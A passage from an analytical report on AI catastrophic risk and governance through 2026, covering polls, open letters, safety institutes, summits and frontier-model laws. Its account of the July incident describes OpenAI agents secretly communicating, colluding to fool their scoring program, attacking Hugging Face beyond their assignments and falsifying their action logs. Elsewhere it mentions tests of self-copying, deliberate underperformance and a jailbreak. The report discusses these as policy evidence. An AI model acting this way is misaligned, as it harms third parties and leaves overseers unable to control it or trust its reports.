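Concern fell by ten points in twenty months and then rose most of the way back. The later samples had about 1,100 people and a margin of error of roughly four points, so the small movements may be noise. But Gallup (2026) found a similar dip with a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

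Nobody had solved alignment in the meantime. People presumably relaxed because the warnings of 2023 had not come true and they were getting used to chatbots. That would be sensible if the danger were visible early, through a little harm each year, but it is less sensible if AI might do almost no harm until it is too late, as Yudkowsky expects.

During this recovery, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another call, this time for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg, 2025). The ban would last until most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public clearly supported building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signers including Hinton and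 Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety soon counted over 50,000 signatures, and the number has since passed 134,000.

Unlike the 2023 sentence, this text proposes a ban. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 sentence but did not sign this text. Agreeing that reducing extinction risk is a priority had required nothing of their companies, while a ban would have ended the work they were doing.

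In the institute's own US poll, 64% favoured holding off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute is a campaign group, so its poll deserves some caution, but later polls by others point the same way.

### 2026: a withheld model and an attack nobody ordered

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. In its technical report, Anthropic said it made this decision because of the model's large increase in capabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the concern was cybersecurity. The model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, so Anthropic gave it to a group of companies to repair their own software. Anthropic had never before published such a report on a model without offering the model commercially. The programmer Simon Willison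 thought the trade-off reasonable, and quoted Anthropic's statement that it hoped to release models of this class eventually, once it had better safeguards.

That took about two months. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. By September, according to the site's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, anyone could use a version that declines risky cybersecurity and biology requests or passes them to weaker models, while vetted organisations could use the same model with looser limits. The episode had little to do with extinction, but it is a fairly good example of a developer acting on a danger before anyone was hurt, although Anthropic still learned how dangerous the model was by building it first.

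In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, and it gave many of its agents (copies of a model that work on a task by themselves) tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of fooling the program that scored their answers. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently for clues about the scoring. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that the first public accounts had suggested one or two agents.

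Some of the agents' written reasoning is more worrying than the damage. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignments and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used its models for free. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report. The investigators also admit that some of their choices about wording and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage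 companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concedes that an OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise what the messages meant. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It quarantined the model most responsible and delayed some of its training.

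### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that their staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within days. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate against the pressure on it, rather than fake.

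In the passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Colleagues quickly backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that nobody yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who works on safety there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

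Fortune (2026) counted at least four times since 2023 when more senior people had said something similar, and thought this time was different because of the post's reach and the political moment. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that the July attack had given people a concrete picture of AI going wrong when they were already anxious about jobs and data centers. She also complains that Coxon named no project to stop, no law to pass and no specific wrongdoing. The computer scientist Cal Newport was more disturbed by the colleagues who agreed with Coxon, as his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, suggests.

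One mark of a surviving world is that many people raise lethal problems. Forlini's complaint bears on this mark because the problems have to be specific, and fear alone is not enough. Coxon's post names few specific problems, and the one-sentence statement of 2023 names none. The METR report describes several in detail, and Hubinger's job is to look for them. More people are doing this in 2026 than when Yudkowsky felt he was writing his list alone, and some of them work for the developers. The mark therefore seems partly present, though it is harder to say whether these people are finding the problems that matter most.

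Polls in the following weeks found that the public was worried. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey from 13–15 September in which 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the same survey, 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. This figure isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 43%, because Quinnipiac's wording is broader and people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. Asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

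YouGov's repeated question is a better guide to change. According to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned in 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the figure barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

### Whether waiting for evidence was reasonable

Amodei changed his mind that summer too. In September, he gave two reasons for now wanting developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he had seen in the July attack what misaligned agents could do together. He still says the idea of a slowdown in 2023 "made little sense back then", and asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so he compares studying their alignment to studying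 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks there is a great deal to learn from studying today's models.

In Yudkowsky's 2022 text, waiting for experimental evidence is what people do in worlds that die. Amodei's remark looks like an example of it.

But Amodei can defend himself using Yudkowsky's own premise that lessons from weak systems often fail to carry over to strong ones. If that is true, six months spent on GPT-4 would have taught researchers little about the behaviour that worries them now. A pause that produced nothing might also have made companies and governments less willing to agree to another. Amodei also took the danger seriously. He signed the one-sentence 2023 statement, and Anthropic studied alignment throughout. The evidence later emerged without anyone being killed, much as Christiano had predicted.

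The kind of trouble seen in July was not a surprise, which supports Yudkowsky's view. OpenAI blames it largely on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended. Its example is a boat-racing program from a decade ago that kept circling to collect the same targets. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warned that people could not rely on watching a capable system's behaviour, because it could choose what to show them. He also warned that separate AI systems might cooperate with each other and not with humans. He meant far more sophisticated cooperation than leaving notes, but developers had years of warning about cheating, concealment and collusion. The developers tightened their safeguards after an attack on another company.

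The timing also supports his argument. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If Amodei is right, waiting for evidence has left at most a year between a clear demonstration and a disaster. After the messages were first seen, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing. One of the METR report's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

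Amodei's question about the extra time also had an answer in 2023. The signers of the pause letter wanted outside audits, regulators and a way to track computing power, none of which requires a deceptive model to set up. His first proposal in 2026, to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies, is close to what the signers had asked for. Such evaluators might have understood the messages in May. His objection is fairly strong against a pause for alignment experiments, but much weaker against a pause for building institutions.

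Judging by the evidence from July, the world still lacks one mark of a surviving world, which is having answers before running experiments. The withholding of Mythos is a partial exception. How bad this is depends on whether there will be more incidents that people survive and learn from. Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about that more than they disagree about 2023.

### What a signature is worth

The day the 2023 sentence appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and the signers who ran AI companies kept building it. In the Politico survey, 26% of Americans still called AI executives' warnings marketing, while about half believed the executives meant them, as the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. But in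 the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Even if every signer was sincere, signing required little sacrifice. Executives in a doomed world would probably sign such a statement about as readily as those in a surviving one, so by the earlier arithmetic the signatures have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Sacrifices are better evidence. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Mythos. But a sacrifice mostly proves that someone believes what they say, not that they are right or that anyone else will act.

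The better defence of signing is that it makes later action easier. A politician who wants to regulate AI can point to the signatures of the people who build it, and an executive who wants to slow down knows that rivals have admitted the danger. Common Dreams recounts that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay within days of its publication. Each of them had signed one of the 2023 texts. It is hard to know how much those signatures contributed, since the July attack might have brought the same agreement without them. The signatures had not been enough by themselves, because the signers had kept racing for three years.

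The heads of some other AI companies were less supportive, and President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings, though a slowdown would need their help. Trump wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. According to Cumhuriyet, he also alleged a sick conspiracy behind the talk of AI getting out of control and argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. An opinion piece in Common Dreams attributes his position to a belief that AI has kept the stock market high and a worry that a slowdown would hurt the economy.

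Voters may not push him hard to change course. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from mid-September, found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

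## Summits and safety institutes: what governments can now find out

Since 2023, several governments have hired people to examine AI models that haven't been released, which they can do if the developer agrees. Voters who fear AI have no way to examine these models themselves. Most of what governments have built since then helps them find out whether a model is dangerous, but a government can learn that it is and still have no power to stop it.

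### Four summits

Britain began a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the aims were to strengthen the science of frontier AI risk, to let companies present and improve their safety frameworks, and to build cooperation on risks that cross borders. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and listed "unintended issues of control" among the causes of risk. The declaration imposed no specific obligations, but on the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

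Six months later in Seoul, ministers were more specific, describing models that might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission. China attended but did not sign. The ministers also agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, with proposals due before the next summit. This was probably the most useful idea from the summits, because a threshold links a test to a decision. If governments have already agreed which result is too dangerous, a developer can't easily argue about it afterwards. Companies also made promises at Seoul, including some about thresholds.

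Governments did not agree on any thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, complained that the summit's 799-word statement was more about economic opportunity than about the measures begun at Bletchley and Seoul. China, India and the African Union Commission are on the list of signatories published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025), but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

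The United States and Britain had nearly opposite reasons for not signing. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, according to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. A British spokesperson quoted in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have been defending what it had started at Bletchley. That interpretation is generous, since the prime minister's spokesman also said that Britain signs what is in its national interest.

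The United States did sign the summit declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, along with Britain, China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and offers voluntary projects, mostly about spreading AI's benefits. The head of the American delegation said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

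| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who held back | Loss of control in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | Named as a source of risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Described in detail |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and blocs | United States, Britain | Absent |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | No leading AI power | Absent |

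The number of signatories roughly tripled while the warning about control disappeared. These changes are probably connected, because a text that 80 governments can accept tends to leave out whatever some of them dislike. Many countries also had more immediate worries, such as jobs and dependence on a few foreign companies. An analysis on the trade site eTrade for all welcomed the Paris text for shifting attention from long-term to short-term risks.

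The summits' final texts grew weaker after Seoul, but the summits left behind working bodies that do not depend on the next summit's statement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* names two lasting results, an international network of safety institutes and a scientific report.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts wrote each full edition, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries. The reports summarise evidence and do not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about policy can more easily accept the same account of the facts.

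The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* said that experts disagreed widely about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report also described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is clear, their measures may prove unnecessary or useless. If they wait, a sudden jump in capability may leave no time to respond. This is close to the complaint in *AGI Ruin* about people who wait for experiments, except that Bengio's group also sees real drawbacks to acting early.

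The 2026 edition reports that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which has made reliable testing before release harder. This strengthens the worry that systems may change their behavior during tests in order to pass them. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

### How the British institute works

British ministers set up a task force with £100 million in 2023, and at the Bletchley summit they turned it into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, so it has had to rely on developers' consent to see their models. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, many of them from universities and AI companies, and a budget of about £66 million a year. That budget is large for a government research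 team but tiny compared with what a frontier developer spends.

A developer that agrees to a test gives the institute access to a model before release. Sometimes it supplies a version with the usual refusals removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for a user who bypassed those refusals. The testers ask the model difficult questions about biology and chemistry and compare its answers with those of experts. They also give it software tools and hacking tasks to complete by itself. Another team attacks the safeguards, looking for wording that makes the model answer requests it should refuse. Others look for abilities that would matter if a model were working against its makers, such as copying itself to another computer or deliberately doing badly on a test.

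If the results are bad, the institute tells the developer and briefs officials, and the developer decides what to do. The institute does not certify models as safe and has described itself as a second check, not a regulator. This can still work well. In 2025 its testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI made repairs. But OpenAI wanted to fix these flaws and could do so fairly easily. If a result could only be dealt with by cancelling a product, the institute could do little more than object.

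Its findings have become more alarming. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on its self-copying tasks at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. The tasks were simplified versions of steps a model would have to take to escape, and the institute thought models were still unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The test gave the government its own measurement of a danger that it would otherwise have known about only from Anthropic. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

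Three days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. They also added a team on criminal misuse. Some people feared, with some reason, that the focus on security would crowd out work on loss of control, but the institute has kept working on that subject and has since funded outside research on alignment. The change seems to have had little effect on its work on the risks this report covers.

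### The American body

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of the British institute's budget. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that year to let it test their models, and it tested some of them with the British institute before release. In 2025 its testers found an attack that could take over another user's ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

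Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. This changed more than the British renaming did. Lutnick told CAISI to study demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign models, and to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. A model escaping human control is a more speculative danger and fits poorly with that focus, although CAISI can still examine some of the abilities a model would need to escape.

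CAISI's position then became precarious, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days into the job. In May it told CAISI to take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI went on testing models privately, but the people who spoke to the Journal thought its future was in doubt.

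Some of the companies that CAISI tests supported it. OpenAI talked to officials about the importance of preserving CAISI, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that the company also called for a legal requirement that CAISI test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspects a commercial motive as well as real concern, since large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones, and the tests might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI could hardly have made such a specific proposal if CAISI had not already existed, which is some evidence that having a weak institute can make it easier to ask for a stronger one.

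### Reviews before release in the United States

The order to stop publishing came while officials were carrying out an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June 2026. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Mythos had alarmed officials who until then had wanted to leave AI companies alone. Trump had put off signing an earlier version in May because he worried it would slow American companies down. That version would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final one allows 30.

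The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, decides which models qualify. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. Washington still has other powers over developers. Ten days later, Anthropic had to take two models offline to comply with a separate directive about foreign users, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026).

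Officials finished the detailed rules by early August and kept them secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* also reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even say who took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a critic accepts that some details could help attackers but sees no reason to hide the criteria. The critic argues that outsiders need them to tell a sound review from a political favour.

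Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing when officials have missed something. Officials can still learn about a danger in secret, and the NSA may well be better at judging cyberattacks than a small civilian office. The choice of subject seems to me a bigger limitation than secrecy, or at least a less noticed one.

A cyber test measures what a model can do when asked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without being asked, during OpenAI's own testing, when a review shortly before release might not yet have begun.

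In October Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has not said what powers it will have. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so the report may treat slowness as the main danger.

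The task force has already affected diplomacy. France spent September and October trying to set up a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying Politico Europe, reports that every G7 member except the United States was ready to make a joint statement, but Washington asked them to wait for its own assessment. An American official called the French plan vague and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force as the administration's approach. France intends to try again in December.

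### The United Nations

The UN moved more slowly than the summits but included more countries. In 2024, an advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) describes the panel's first preliminary report, from July 2026, which lists risks including misinformation, discrimination, cyberattacks and superintelligence that people might struggle to control.

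The panel was blunter by September, warning on the first day of the General Assembly's main week that current safeguards were "unravelling" and citing the attack on Hugging Face (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). On the same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Dario Amodei then briefed the Security Council with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

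Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but was understandably impatient for laws and a halt to the most dangerous work. Still, a head of government who raised loss of control at the UN in 2022 would have seemed eccentric, and in 2026 it was a main subject of the week.

On 23 November, at a meeting in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with shared safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for almost all of that year, and a secretary-general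 cannot make the United States or China agree to anything.

### The Paris Call

Two weeks before Guterres spoke, President Emmanuel Macron had gathered about fifty participants, some by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI safety and security. It has little in common with the Paris text of 2025. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), evaluations under the Call are to give special attention to loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection and to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have ways to shut those models down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

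The work is to build on the international network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped the word "safety" from their names, even as governments have started to write about loss of control again.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the countries that signed. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary attended. Britain took part but is not on BetaKit's list. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and promised to put AI high on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to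 Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan is not on BetaKit's list either, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts it among the supporters.

The Call is voluntary and has no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. The absence of Google, Meta and every Chinese developer may matter more than the lack of enforcement. Public test results from OpenAI and Anthropic would be useful, but an early-warning system that leaves out the others could easily miss the incident it was meant to catch.

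### What the institutes contribute to the five marks

None of this amounts to a public written plan. The Paris Call and Guterres's proposal are agreements, or requests for agreements, to develop a framework later.

The institutes come closest to meeting Yudkowsky's criterion that in a surviving world many people would be raising lethal problems. In June 2022 no government employed a team to look for such problems in frontier models, and Britain now pays more than 100 technical staff to do roughly this kind of work. Much of it concerns known dangers, such as weapons and hacking, and a smaller part looks for new ways alignment could fail. Yudkowsky might not count most of it, but the work on whether models can copy themselves or deliberately underperform is fairly close to what he described.

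The institutes help a little with getting answers before experiments. They can test a model and warn the public about it before the developer releases it. But, as with Mythos, the developer has already built the model by then and may have been using it internally for months.

Supporters of the institutes can argue that any serious plan would need them. If governments agreed to halt at some level of capability, someone would have to measure that level in a way that rival countries trusted, and it takes years to hire such people and develop the tests. A government that waited for the agreement before building an institute would probably be too late. Critics worry that an institute without powers can only watch, and that its existence lets politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

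Nuclear inspection offers some support to both. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. They could not force it to comply, but their finding helped bring about a 1994 deal that froze plutonium production for about eight years. The deal then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The finding led to a delay because other governments were willing to act on it. The inspectors also had a right of entry under a treaty North Korea had signed, whereas the British institute relied on invitations from developers.

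## Frontier-model laws: what developers must do, and who could stop a model

The British institute relies on invitations, but a law could require developers to submit to outside tests, or to stop when a government tells them to. Most frontier-model laws so far give nobody the power to stop a model.

Some of the possible duties would burden a developer more than others. The lightest is to publish a safety policy. Next come reporting dangerous incidents to the government and letting outsiders test models or audit the company. Obeying an official order to stop is heavier, and the heaviest is not building certain systems at all. This ranking is rough, since a power to stop models has little effect if nobody can meet the conditions for using it.

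| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Heaviest duty | Who could stop a model under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Withdraw a model on request, or pay fines | European Commission, in the EU market only |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Refrain from releasing unreasonably risky models | A court |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Report incidents | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Report incidents | Nobody |
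| FRONTIER Act (US) | Before the House, under revision | Obey an order to stop | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft (US) | Not introduced | Obey an order to stop | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Sobel's bill (UK) | No government support | Refrain from building superintelligence | The government |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (US) | In committee | Refrain from building superintelligence | A new federal department |

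### What is already law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest of the laws in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (partly by attacking it), reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice from July 2025 describes these duties in more detail. Every company that signs it must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

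These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began. EU lawmakers have postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the duties for the largest models. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

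The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. So one public authority already has the legal power to take a frontier model off a large market. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and it applies only to the European market. A company in San Francisco could train a dangerous system and use it for its own research without selling anything in Europe, and Yudkowsky would consider even that internal use dangerous.

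California came close to a stronger law, SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Penalties for the worst violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for repeat violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

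Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish a safety framework, a policy specifying which risks trigger which safeguards. They must also publish reports on new models, send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state, and protect whistleblowers. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Anthropic preferred federal rules but was unwilling to wait for "consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

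SB 53 legally binds a company to the promises in its own published framework, but the company may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum would be 3%, or $300 million.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and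 is setting up an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed its own frontier-safety law, SB 315.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so the state could have required a report only under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A law meant to give early warning should probably cover such an event unambiguously.

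### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government took two models off the market in June 2026 without using any of these laws. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

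The Commerce Department based the order on export controls, which govern the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners and can apply even when they are in the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of such controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, thinks the statute looks broad enough at first glance but its application to AI is unsettled. The model stays on American computers while people abroad use it over the internet, so it isn't obvious what has been exported.

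The letter cited national security but gave no specifics. According to Reddie, Amazon's chief executive had passed on to officials a company researcher's report of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders had no way to check because the letter lacked details.

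On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a post quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is striking because President Trump's order on voluntary reviews had ruled out compulsory licences only four weeks earlier.

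The worry was about people using Fable 5 to attack computers. Fear of losing control of the models seems to have played no part, and nobody involved is reported to have said that the model might act against its makers.

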